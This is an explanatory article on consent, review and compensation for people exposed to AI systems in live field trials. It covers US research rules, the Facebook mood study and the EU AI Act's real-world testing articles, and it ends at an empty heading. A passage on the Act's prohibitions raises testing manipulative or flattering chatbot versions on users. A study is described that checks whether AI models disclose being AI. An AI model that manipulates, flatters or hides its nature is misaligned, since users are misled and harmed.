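# Consent and compensation for people exposed to AI systems in live field trials

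## What is a live AI field trial, and what does research ethics ask of it?

A field trial of an AI system tests it in its intended setting, on people going about their ordinary business. Hospitals run such trials on patients, government departments on their own staff, and internet companies on anyone who logs in, while car companies run them on public roads. Many of the people involved do not know that a test is under way, and some never use the system. The term *exposed person* covers anyone whom a system on trial can affect, including these people.

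Field trials raise the questions of when the organisation running the trial must ask people for consent before exposing them to the system, and who pays if the system harms them. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists have worked on both questions for decades in medical and psychological research. People disagree about how far their answers apply to a chatbot or a driverless car.

### Forms of field trial

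In the dissertation *Prototype Ethics*, the Delft philosopher Joost Mollen (2025) calls this kind of activity "real-world research", meaning the testing of a technology in a natural, uncontrolled environment that is, or resembles, the place where it will eventually be used. Mollen's examples range from self-driving cars to street lights designed to alter the mood of a nightlife district. For AI systems, five forms matter most.

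The clinical trial has the strictest definition, set out in the Common Rule, the US regulation that governs research on people when a federal agency funds or conducts it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), investigators in a clinical trial assign people in advance to one or more interventions, possibly including a placebo, and evaluate the effects on health-related outcomes. For example, a hospital is running a clinical trial if it gives some patients' doctors an AI diagnostic tool, leaves the other patients with usual care, and compares how the two groups fare.

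In a public-sector pilot, a government body tries a system on its own work before deciding whether to adopt it. *LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) describes several pilots of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). Britain's education department tested ChatGPT as an aid for officials who summarise and compare training plans. The US Department of Defense tested five different models, partly to see whether they could speed up access to internal information. A pilot doesn't need a control group or even a hypothesis, since the aim is often just to get the technology working in a new setting.

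A road test puts a self-driving vehicle into ordinary traffic. An A/B test randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares the results, much like a randomised clinical trial, though the outcome may be clicks instead of health. In a staged rollout, a developer first releases a system to a small group, to catch faults while they affect few people, and then widens the release. A staged rollout doesn't require a comparison.

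These forms overlap. A staged rollout that holds back a random group of users for comparison is also an A/B test. A hospital project that assigns patients to different treatments and measures their health fits the definition of a clinical trial, even if the hospital calls it a pilot.

### Why developers test on the public

Mollen argues that developers cannot learn enough about a system by testing it only in the laboratory, where the public is not exposed to it.

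The usual laboratory method is the benchmark, a standardised test that lets evaluators compare models. Stanford's HELM, for example, runs a model through scenarios from mathematics questions to summarisation and scores it on accuracy, bias, toxicity and other measures. A benchmark tests only the capabilities its designers thought to look for. A model that scores well may not perform as well in a workplace with its own routines and pressures. A score labelled "fairness" may not measure fairness, because the designers never settled what the word means. Examining a model also does not reveal some of its consequences, such as the automation of jobs.

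*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes a slightly different distinction, between first-order questions about a system's immediate output, such as whether a summary is accurate, and second-order questions about what happens once people use the system, such as whether the summaries help anyone. Benchmarks cover only first-order questions, and the paper describes their failure to capture how people interpret and act on AI output as arguably their greatest weakness. A diagnostic tool with an excellent benchmark score could still do harm in a clinic where tired staff stop checking its answers.

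Forecasting is the other alternative to a live test. In a Delphi study, for example, researchers question a panel of experts until the experts approach a consensus on where a technology is heading. But people and institutions interact in ways that no one can predict with confidence. Mollen connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that society has the most control over a technology early on, when it knows least about the effects, and has lost much of that control by the time it knows them.

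Every technology has these problems to some degree, but Mollen argues that language models have them worse because they are opaque and can behave in unexpected ways. OpenAI's GPT series grew from about 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in 2018 to 175 billion in GPT-3, and nobody can tell what a model of that size will do by inspecting its parameters. Larger models also seem to acquire abilities that smaller ones lacked. Some researchers think this "emergence" is partly a product of how evaluators choose their metrics, but even if they are right, nobody has a full list of what a large model can do.

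Mollen also presents a moral argument for field trials, taken from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. A small, closely watched trial does less damage than a full release, and it reveals problems while there is still time to fix them. Mollen doubts the claim about fixing them. An engineer can redesign a toaster that burns people, but no one can tell from one bad answer which part of a language model needs replacing. A school or ministry that rents access to a model cannot alter it, so it can only change how it uses the model or stop using it. The objection is weaker for developers testing their own models, because they can retrain a model or withdraw a version.

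So there is a strong case for using field trials to gain knowledge, but it does not determine who should bear the risk while others learn.

### Who is exposed

Exposed people stand in different relations to a system, and it helps to separate four of them.

- A **user** chooses to use the system, like someone who opens a social media app and receives one of two versions under comparison.
- A **professional operator** uses it as part of a job, like the British official comparing training plans with ChatGPT.
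- The **subject of a decision** is the person whom the output is about, like a traveller at a border where the authorities are trying out migration-management software.
- A **bystander** neither uses the system nor is the intended subject of its output, like a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car on test.

One trial can expose people in several different roles. For example, when researchers study whether a language model can find errors in homework, the teacher who runs the model is an operator and the pupil is the person being assessed.

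These differences determine whether people can be asked for consent. A company can ask its users on screen. An employer can ask its staff, although refusing an employer has consequences. A border agency can inform travellers but can hardly offer them an alternative. A developer does not know in advance which pedestrians will be crossing. As Mollen points out, people can thus become research subjects merely by living in or passing through the place where a test happens.

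### The Belmont principles

Most of the vocabulary for judging such situations comes from *The Belmont Report*, a 1979 document from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It was written by a national commission that Congress had created in 1974 to identify the ethical principles behind research on human beings. The cases the commission worked from included the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed the course of untreated syphilis in poor, rural black men and withheld effective treatment long after it was generally available.

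The commissioners named three principles and derived a practice from each.

*Respect for persons* means treating people as capable of making their own choices, and protecting those whose capacity to choose is limited. Researchers apply this principle by obtaining informed consent.

*Beneficence* is an obligation to avoid harm, and to maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. Researchers apply it by systematically weighing risks and benefits. Knowledge that society gains counts as a benefit, but the commissioners held that effects on the immediate research subject should normally carry special weight.

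*Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor ward patients served as research subjects while private patients received most of the improved care. Justice requires fair selection of subjects, so investigators should not pick people because they are easy to reach or manipulate. Mollen sees the same danger in AI testing, which may shift towards regions with weak oversight and people who know little about the risks.

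The principles can conflict. The argument that a small trial prevents larger harms later is based on beneficence. Someone could agree that the trial would prevent those harms and still object, out of respect for persons, to running it on people who never consented.

### Practice and research

The principles apply to research, which the Belmont Report distinguishes from practice by its purpose. Practice means interventions designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research means an activity designed to test a hypothesis, permit conclusions to be drawn and so contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A doctor who tries something new is therefore not automatically doing research, although the commissioners wanted radically new procedures to be formally researched at an early stage. As a general rule, an activity that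 contains any element of research should undergo review.

AI trials fit poorly into the Belmont Report's distinction between practice and research. A company that runs an A/B test is not acting solely for the good of the particular user, so the test is not practice in Belmont's sense. But the company can argue that the test is not research either, because its aim is a better product rather than generalisable knowledge. The commissioners knew their scheme had limits. In a footnote, they declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left the problem to a successor body.

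Later definitions have not removed the difficulty. The Common Rule's definition of research covers "testing, and evaluation" but still requires that the work be designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The World Health Organization (WHO) ethics committee also looks for an intent to generate new knowledge, but its definition expressly includes people whom investigators affect by altering their environment. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) suggests that the concept of research may need to expand, for instance to include commercial product development. It also warns that AI researchers may not realise they are doing research on human beings. Even when their work is research on human beings, private companies often have no legal duty to seek review.

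### Review, consent and minimal risk

When a study requires review, an institutional review board (IRB), usually called a research ethics committee outside the United States, reviews it before it begins. *IRB membership* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a board to have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are scientific, someone whose main concerns are nonscientific, and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest.

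The board's duties under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) closely follow the Belmont principles. The board must find that the investigators have minimised the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the expected knowledge, that the investigators will select subjects equitably, and that they will seek consent as the regulation requires. It can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

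The board's review can leave out some of the risks that AI raises. The board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, which excludes many of the social consequences that worry critics of AI. It also weighs only risks to "subjects", meaning people about whom the investigator obtains information. If a developer records how its test car behaves but nothing about the people nearby, a literal reading of that definition excludes a pedestrian whom the car puts at risk.

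The Belmont Report divides consent into three elements: information, comprehension and voluntariness. It says that research subjects may want to know more than patients do, because subjects take on a risk that their own care does not require. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists the information that investigators must give. They must tell people that the study is research, what it is for, how long their part in it will last and what will happen to them. They must also explain the foreseeable risks, the expected benefits, any appropriate alternatives, how far records will stay confidential, whom to contact, and that people can refuse or leave without penalty. Consent given by ticking a box at sign-up, years before anyone designed the experiment, would probably not meet these requirements.

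A board may waive consent under certain conditions. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, lists minimal risk first. The Code of Federal Regulations defines risk as minimal when the anticipated harm or discomfort is no more likely and no more severe than what people normally face in everyday life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

This definition is harder to apply to an AI system than to a blood test. It is based on anticipated harm, which the board must estimate from benchmarks and forecasts, and the trial is being held because of their shortcomings. The definition also covers only the risk to each person and leaves out the total harm. If a hypothetical change to a chatbot gave each of 50 million users an extra one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, the risk to any one user would be very small, but about 50 people would be seriously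 harmed.

### Payment and compensation

Research ethics distinguishes payment for taking part from compensation for injury. Payment for taking part goes to a known person for their time and trouble, on terms settled beforehand. The standard worry is that it may be too generous. The Belmont Report classes an excessive reward as undue influence because it can lead people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Compensation for injury is paid afterwards to someone the trial has harmed, and the worry is that they may receive nothing.

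US consent rules do little to remove that worry. For research above minimal risk, the Code of Federal Regulations requires investigators to explain *whether* any compensation or medical treatment is available if injury occurs. They can comply by saying that there is no compensation. Consent forms cannot release anyone from liability for negligence, so an injured person keeps the right to sue. A sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, may promise no-fault compensation, which is paid without proof of negligence, but this consent rule does not require it. For research at or below minimal risk, investigators need not mention compensation or treatment.

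In AI field trials, compensation is a much harder problem than consent. A sponsor can pay participants only if it has recruited them and so knows who they are. But the injured person may be a bystander who never saw a consent form, and Mollen notes that compensation becomes difficult or impossible if researchers cannot identify who was harmed. Causation can also be hard to prove. A pedestrian struck by a test car knows what happened, but a user who acted on bad advice from one version of a chatbot may not know that there were two versions, and would have to show that the loss would not have happened without the advice.

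## Which AI tests fall under research-ethics rules?

In the United States, whether research-ethics rules cover an AI test depends mostly on who runs it and why, and only partly on what it does to people. A university may need a review board's approval to try a chatbot on forty volunteers, while a company can try a similar one on millions of customers without outside approval.

HHS tells hospitals to decide whether the Common Rule applies by asking four questions in order. Is the activity research? Does it involve human subjects? Does it qualify for an exemption? Does the federal government conduct or support it, or has the institution given the government a written assurance that covers it? The answer to any one of these can place a test outside the rule. Tests of medical products may also fall under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) separate research rules.

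### The four questions

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. Almost any competent A/B test is systematic, so disputes are usually about whether the test is designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The regulation does not define "generalizable", but the word "designed" suggests looking at whether the people running the test set out to learn something about people or chatbots that would hold elsewhere, or only whether a new version suits their own customers.

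Whether a test counts as research does not depend on whether its results are published. HHS notes that people publish accounts of non-research projects because others may find them interesting, and that a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it. Keeping the results secret therefore does not turn a company's experiment into product development.

The definition of research in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) excludes authorised operational activities in support of intelligence, homeland security or defence. A border agency testing migration-management software might rely on this exclusion, no matter how much the trial affected travellers.

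The definition of a human subject includes people whose information investigators obtain through an "intervention", which can mean manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. Someone would therefore count as a human subject if investigators changed how a chatbot answered them and recorded their reaction. Analysing old chat logs would not make the users human subjects, as long as the investigators cannot readily tell whose logs they are and did not generate the conversations for the study.

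Three exemptions matter for AI. The first covers research on normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings, including comparisons of teaching methods, if it is unlikely to impair pupils' learning. Whether an AI tutor is yet a normal educational practice is debatable. The second covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have lasting ill effects; the regulation gives an online game as an example. Participants must be adults who agree in advance to take part and, if the study misleads them, to being misled. The third covers projects that federal agencies run or support to study public benefit and service programmes, including the procedures for obtaining benefits. An agency testing a chatbot on benefit claimants might therefore not need a review board, although it would have to list the project publicly before starting.

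Whether a test has a federal connection is the simplest of the four questions. The Baltimore hospital group GBMC notes that institutions may extend the rule to all their research, whoever pays for it.

According to Marshall University's *What Constitutes Research*, the FDA's rules cover experiments that involve a test article and at least one human subject and that meet conditions about submission to the agency. These experiments don't have to be federally funded or designed to produce generalizable knowledge. A test article can be a medical device, which legally includes some diagnostic software. A private company testing such software on patients may therefore need review even if the Common Rule does not apply.

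### Three cases

Suppose university psychologists test whether talking to a chatbot every evening for a month makes adults less lonely. This is research with human subjects. The benign-intervention exemption does not apply, because a month is not brief and the effects could last. If the psychologists have a federal grant, a board must review the study. Otherwise, whether it needs review depends on what the university has promised or requires of its own staff.

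A ten-minute session in which consenting adults solve puzzles with a chatbot could well be exempt, but the psychologists running it should not decide that themselves. The Maryland Attorney General (2002), in a letter about the state's research law, quoted federal advice that investigators should have no authority to declare their own studies exempt.

A hospital might introduce an AI tool that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then check its records to see whether deaths fall. This case is harder to classify. Hospitals call such work quality improvement, and HHS says that most quality improvement is not research. The University of Illinois quotes the limit on this exception, which is that the project's only purposes must be to put a practice in place to improve care and to collect data on it for clinical, practical or administrative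 ends.

In one of HHS's examples, a group of hospitals adopts a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors, then checks whether errors have fallen as expected. By contrast, HHS says a project may be research on human subjects if it introduces an *untested* clinical intervention partly to gather scientific evidence of how well it works.

Much therefore depends on whether the sepsis tool is untested. Good results on past records from other hospitals, which the vendor will cite, are no substitute for a field trial. If the hospital is using the tool on patients for the first time and comparing wards to find out whether it works, the project looks closer to the untested intervention than to the known procedure. A hospital that calls the project quality improvement can reclassify it as research later, but by then the first patients will already have been exposed. The University of Illinois,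 for example, requires review when a local project grows into a research study.

Suppose a chatbot company gives a random half of its users a warmer, more affectionate version and measures how often they come back. If its staff want to learn how warmth affects people's attachment to chatbots, they are arguably seeking generalizable knowledge, even if the company says it only wants a better product. The users are human subjects because the company has altered their environment to study them. The benign-intervention exemption does not apply because the users did not agree in advance.

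Even if the company lost all of these arguments, it would still have no obligations under the Common Rule, because it has no federal grant, has signed no assurance and is not selling a medical product. These criteria don't depend on the risk to users, some of whom may be as lonely as the psychologists' volunteers and may talk to the chatbot for just as long.

### What binds a private company

State law can extend the federal research rules to studies without federal funding. Since October 2002, Maryland has required anyone conducting research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* applies this requirement to all such research, regardless of any limits on scope in the regulations themselves. According to the Maryland Attorney General, review boards must also show their minutes to anyone who asks, after removing confidential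 material.

The statute extends the federal rules, but with limits. In a 2002 letter, the Attorney General concluded that the federal exemptions still apply. The federal definition of research also still applies, so a company can still argue that it was only testing a product. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop unlawful research but, according to Justia's *Maryland Health*, cannot sue if a federal agency has determined that an investigation is not warranted.

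Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, argued that scientific experiments on users without consent or institutional oversight raise serious legal as well as ethical concerns. In 2014, as a law professor at the University of Maryland, he had asked the state to act against Facebook, which had altered users' news feeds to see how their moods changed, and against the dating site OkCupid. According to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, he first asked both companies for their review boards' minutes. Facebook refused and OkCupid did not reply, which he took as an admission that they had no boards. Facebook maintained that neither the Common Rule nor Maryland's law applied to research in those circumstances. Doug Gansler, then the state's Attorney General, said his office would review the complaint.

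Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) calls Grimmelmann's reading of the statute a stretch and warns that enforcing it would put very basic experiments at legal risk in all sorts of industries. The worry is fair for a shop comparing two layouts, although the definition of research already excludes a test that tells one firm which of its own layouts sells more. The worry has less force for the Facebook study, which the researchers published in a scientific journal as a finding about human emotion.

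The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without having to establish that they are research. Critics of the Facebook study urged it to do so. They argued that hiding experiments is deceptive if a reasonable person would want to know about them before using a service, and that an experiment can be unfair if users cannot avoid it and get nothing from it. They cited a survey in which 57% of respondents who knew of the study said they would not want someone they cared about to be included. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, also filed a complaint. However, *Informed Consent for Human Testing* (2016) points out that without specific regulation, such lapses can be corrected only case by case.

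The agency has since turned to AI companies. In 2026 the FTC invited comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a company that distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological aims could be deceiving consumers, who reasonably expect objectivity and accuracy. The same reasoning could apply to a company that secretly gave half its users a less accurate model, but the proposal addresses ideology, not experiments. In October 2026 the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the subpoenas concerned safety incidents (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), while Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that they concerned consumer harms. The FTC can ask whether a company misled or hurt its customers, but it has no general rule that experiments on customers need consent or a review board.

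### Internal review

A company can also set up its own review process. Outsiders know little about how well these processes work, because companies seldom have to publish their reviewers' decisions. A former Facebook data scientist wrote in 2014 that no review board had scrutinised decisions to run experiments for internal purposes. Facebook said that year that a panel drawn from 50 internal experts was now reviewing research "beyond routine product testing", a description that probably excludes most A/B tests.

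The public record on today's chatbot makers is no better. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025), the FTC ordered seven of them to hand over information so that it could study how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots, which suggests that this information was not public.

Mollen says internal review usually lacks three features of academic review: it is imposed by an outside body, can be mandatory, and can stop a study. Not every university committee can stop a study, however. When University of Zurich researchers tested AI-written arguments on an online forum, their committee's advice was not binding. Mollen also cites research on European technology companies by Stahl and colleagues, who found that innovators recognised some ethical concerns but dealt with them piecemeal, concentrating on immediate issues and legal compliance.

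Many academic journals also make ethics review a condition of publication. AI conferences were slow to follow. In the early 2020s, about 9% of papers at two leading conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, reported collecting original data from people. Fewer than one in four of those papers confirmed independent ethical review, informed consent or payment of participants. Some of the others may have had review without mentioning it, so the figure measures reporting, not misconduct. Practice may also have improved in the several years since.

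Newer standards for AI trials don't focus on protecting participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes five principles for trials that randomly give people access to AI. Four concern the validity of the results, and the fifth concerns transparency.

Government AI institutes also run studies on people. The Common Rule covers research by US federal employees, but not the work of a foreign body such as the UK AI Security Institute. For *REALITYTEST* (2026), researchers at the UK institute asked 503 people in Britain about times they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. They then asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say to find out, and used the answers to test whether AI models disclose that they are AI. Under the US rules, these volunteers would be human subjects, although the study would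 probably be exempt as a survey. A US federal institute would therefore have to check the status of even a harmless, voluntary questionnaire, while a company could quietly change the personality of a chatbot with millions of users without any such check.

### Should academics face stricter rules than companies?

Mollen thinks this division is unjustified. He considers four differences that might justify it and rejects each.

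Company and academic research do not differ consistently in risk, setting or goal. Both include risky and safe studies. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, for example, and plenty of academic research is harmless. Both can also take place in public places, where people have less control over who observes them, so the setting is at most a reason to relax a particular duty, such as consent, for everyone. Researchers in both groups pursue profit, social benefit and curiosity.

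The remaining possibility is that scientists owe the public more because their professional role involves spending public money and depends on public trust. Mollen replies that companies also need trust and test their products on publicly funded infrastructure, while government bodies spend public money on experiments that often aren't covered by ethics rules. He admits that this part of the argument is somewhat inconclusive.

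The reply about risk shows that funding is a poor guide to risk, but Mollen needs more than that, because regulators sometimes use a poor guide when a better one would be too burdensome. This has been the usual defence of the present rule. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* reports a consensus that extending the rule to all research on people would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, and that most of the additional studies would be low-risk ones resembling surveys or quality improvement. But the Common Rule already exempts some low-risk academic studies and lets a single board member approve others. Regulators could sort company tests in the same way, so the burden of reviewing every test does not justify leaving them all unreviewed.

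Mollen's other argument concerns *regulatory arbitrage*, which means avoiding a rule by exploiting an inconsistency between regulations. Academic and corporate researchers often work together, and the corporate partner can do the part that a university board might refuse, then give the academics "existing" data, which may need no review. Something similar happened with the Facebook study, when Cornell University's board decided it need not review its own researchers' work because Facebook had collected the data independently. Mollen notes that others could use the same route deliberately, but does not accuse these researchers of evading review.

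This argument works even if professional roles differ. It also supports a smaller reform than the one Mollen wants. Universities could close the loophole by reviewing any study that their staff help to design, whoever carries it out. This would not affect company tests with no academic partner.

Mollen acknowledges that both arguments are also compatible with lowering the standards for academics. He quotes Grimmelmann, who writes that if corporate experiments can do without consent and oversight, "we should be having a conversation about exempting academics, too." Mollen prefers to raise the standards for companies but leaves others to defend that choice.

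Companies can reply that review would slow down improvements. Developers run many small tests, and users lose something whenever a better version arrives late. Mollen concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether review prevents harm, so he cannot answer by pointing to the harm it prevents. This is a good reason not to send every A/B test to a full board, but a weaker reason to exempt tests that could seriously hurt someone, which are presumably a small share of the total. Review also would not have to delay urgent repairs, because a company that finds a dangerous fault can fix it for everyone without running an experiment.

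Product law already gives users some protection, since they can sue if a product injures them and complain to the FTC if a company deceives them. But these remedies usually come after the harm and depend on somebody noticing it. A user who does not know that a chatbot had two versions is unlikely to blame the one they got. Product law also does not give users the chance to refuse, which is the point of consent. It may do better than the Common Rule on compensation, because it gives some injured people a claim, while the Common Rule does not require anyone to pay them.

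Mollen suggests making market access depend on how a company tests, as the EU AI Act does for some real-world trials of high-risk systems. He accepts that such conditions demand a lot of regulators and researchers and may be disproportionate for some trials.

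## What does the EU AI Act require of real-world tests?

The European Union's AI Act already does some of what Mollen proposes. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems will have to meet a list of requirements before selling them. Article 60 lets a developer test such a system on people beforehand if it meets certain conditions, including getting their informed consent. Whether these conditions apply depends mainly on the system's purpose, not on who funds the test, so private companies must meet them too.

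The Act's definition of real-world testing gives developers a reason to comply with its testing conditions. A temporary test outside the laboratory does not count as putting a system on the market or into service if the developer meets every condition of Article 60, or of the rules on supervised "sandboxes" in Article 57. If the developer does not meet a condition, regulators can treat the test as an ordinary release.

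### Which systems, and since when

Article 60 applies to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include selecting job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI extended it to products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Some online copies of the article, including Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, still have the original wording, which covers only Annex III. The current wording appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and in the Digital Omnibus itself on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

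Section B of Annex I covers cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery. Under a new Article 60a, each member state may allow real-world tests of these products but must then adopt its own framework for them. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) carries over most of Article 60's conditions, but not registration or the requirement that people can reverse the system's decisions, which would make little sense for a self-driving car because a collision can't be undone.

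Some systems with a listed use are exempt from these rules. Under certain conditions, a developer can conclude that its hiring tool poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk, but it must document this assessment and show it to authorities on request. The Act also exempts systems built and put into service solely for scientific research, so a university team studying recruitment with a model built for the study may have no obligations under Article 60.

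Articles 57, 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems themselves until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. For now, the Act therefore restricts testing a hiring system more than selling one. Until December 2027, a company can apparently release such a system without meeting the high-risk requirements or asking applicants for consent under Article 61, although data-protection law and the Act's prohibitions still apply. Systems released before then are exempt from the requirements unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

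### Putting a hiring system on trial

Suppose a company has built a system that ranks job applicants, and wants to try it with three employers in Spain before selling it.

The company must first write a testing plan that describes the test's objectives and method, where and when it will run, which people it will involve, and how the company will organise and monitor it. Spain's market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on the market, must then approve both the plan and the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the Act treats the test as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. An overworked European regulator might therefore let a test go ahead without reading the plan, whereas a backlog at an American review board delays research.

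The authority is also not an ethics committee. Article 60 preserves any ethics review that other laws require but does not add one.

Next, the company registers the test in an EU database under a unique identification number. The company must be established in the EU or appoint a legal representative there. The test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months without fresh approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.

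The company must tell the three employers everything relevant to their decision to take part, give them instructions for using the system, and agree with them on who is responsible for what. The company and the employers must both oversee the test through qualified people who have the training and authority to do so effectively.

Article 60 requires "appropriate" protection for subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, but does not define the term. The Act's separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities is broader because it also covers vulnerability due to a social or economic situation. Someone who has been out of work for two years, or who depends on the benefits office running a test, may therefore get no special protection from Article 60's requirement. Their consent must still be freely given, but this is hard to ensure when the person asking controls a job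 or an income.

Reversibility is probably the hardest condition for a hiring test to meet. People must be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. If an employer fills a post using the ranking, correcting the ranking a month later does not give the rejected applicant the job. Recruiters could choose without seeing the ranking, and the company could compare the two afterwards, but it would not learn how recruiters behave when they see the ranking, which is much of the reason for running a field trial. A benefits agency can at least pay arrears to a claimant the system wrongly turned down, though it cannot undo an eviction in the meantime.

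During the test, the authority can demand information and inspect without warning. The company must report any serious incident. It must then reduce the danger immediately, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against older applicants would presumably qualify. An ordinary ranking error that keeps someone from getting a job might not, even though that is the harm an applicant is most likely to suffer.

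### Telling people and recording their consent

Under Article 61, the developer must obtain each subject's consent before that person takes part. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 61* sets out what the developer must first explain, in concise and understandable terms:

- the nature and objectives of the test, and any inconvenience that taking part may cause;
- the conditions of the test, including how long the person's part in it will last;
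- the right to refuse, and to withdraw at any time, without suffering for it or giving a reason;
- how to ask for someone to reverse or disregard the system's output;
- the test's identification number, and how to contact the developer or its legal representative.

The developer must date and document the consent and give the subject a copy. Subjects who withdraw can ask the developer to delete their personal data immediately and permanently, but withdrawal does not affect what the developer has already done. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, consent to a test is separate from any consent that data-protection law requires for processing personal data.

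The list is shorter than its American counterpart. It includes inconvenience but not risk, expected benefits, alternatives or compensation. The Act's definition of informed consent partly makes up for this by requiring the developer to inform people of every aspect of the test relevant to their decision. That surely includes the chance that the system will wrongly reject them, and arguably whether anyone will compensate them if it does.

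Article 60 is stricter than the Common Rule in that it has no consent waiver for minimal-risk tests. A company that wants to rank 10,000 applicants in a test must ask for their consent, even if each faces little risk and asking would be impractical. This protects applicants but can make the results less reliable. If confident applicants agree more readily than anxious ones, the company will learn less about how its system treats anxious applicants.

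### Who counts as a subject

The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test. In the hiring trial, recruiters operate the system, which ranks applicants, so it is unclear whether the applicants participate.

The rest of the text suggests that they do. Subjects can ask for a decision to be reversed, a right that mostly matters to the person the decision is about. The Act also exempts law enforcement from asking for consent where doing so would prevent a test. That exemption would have little point if the only subjects were the police officers operating the system.

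People whom the test merely affects are probably not subjects. The Act uses a broader term, "affected persons", elsewhere, but not in Articles 60 and 61. Suppose one job applicant refuses to take part, and a recruiter reads her application in the usual way while the system ranks the other applicants. If the system wrongly ranks one of them first, she may lose the job because of the test. A pedestrian near a self-driving car being tested is in a similar position. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, affected persons may complain to a market surveillance authority, but a bystander who never hears about the test is unlikely to do so.

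### Police tests without consent

The law-enforcement exception lets the police test a high-risk system without consent only if asking for consent would prevent the test. For example, they could not realistically ask for consent from the suspects a system is meant to identify. The exception doesn't cover every public authority with coercive powers, because the Act defines law enforcement in terms of crime and threats to public security. A border agency testing a system that sorts asylum applications would ordinarily need the applicants' consent.

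In place of consent, the Act requires that neither the test nor its outcome have any negative effect on the subjects, and that the police delete the subjects' personal data afterwards. Read literally, the ban on negative effects rules out arresting or even questioning someone because of the system's output. The safest design would be to run the system in the background and compare its output with what investigators found by other means.

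This may protect the people tested better than a consent form would, because it limits what the police can do to them. But they have to trust the police to comply. Someone who doesn't know about the test cannot withdraw from it, and deleting the data protects their privacy but also removes evidence they might need to show that the test harmed them.

### Why most chatbot tests fall outside

Most A/B tests of a general chatbot fall outside Article 60 because answering general questions is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The article would apply if a chatbot company built a version for ranking job applicants and tested it on real applicants before release.

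Article 60 also applies only to tests run before a system goes on the market, whereas a typical A/B test compares versions of a product that people already use. Once the hiring company has released its high-risk system, it can randomly give employers different versions without asking applicants for consent under Article 61. The system will have to meet the high-risk requirements if the company releases it, or significantly changes its design, after they start to apply in December 2027. Those requirements should make such experiments safer but will not give applicants a chance to refuse.

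The Act's prohibitions apply whether or not a company calls its activity a test. One bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A company could therefore break the law by testing a sufficiently manipulative chatbot on half its users. The ban would not cover a version that was only somewhat less accurate or more flattering.

### Regulatory sandboxes

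A developer can also test inside an AI regulatory sandbox, where a public authority supervises the development and testing of a new system for a limited time. Each member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other countries. The EU's AI Office may set up another, mainly for systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI on the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office could therefore supervise chatbot tests that Article 60 does not cover, but only if the companies choose to take part.

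The developer and the authority agree a sandbox plan, which can include tests on real people. The authority must agree safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights, and it can suspend a test if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk. Article 61's consent rule covers testing outside sandboxes, and Article 57 contains no consent rule. Unless the authority insists on consent, people might have a weaker right to refuse a supervised test in a sandbox than a test outside one.

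This may reflect the official objectives of sandboxes, which are legal certainty, shared good practice, innovation, regulatory learning and faster access to the market. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on regulatory sandboxes. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

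### What the liability clauses do

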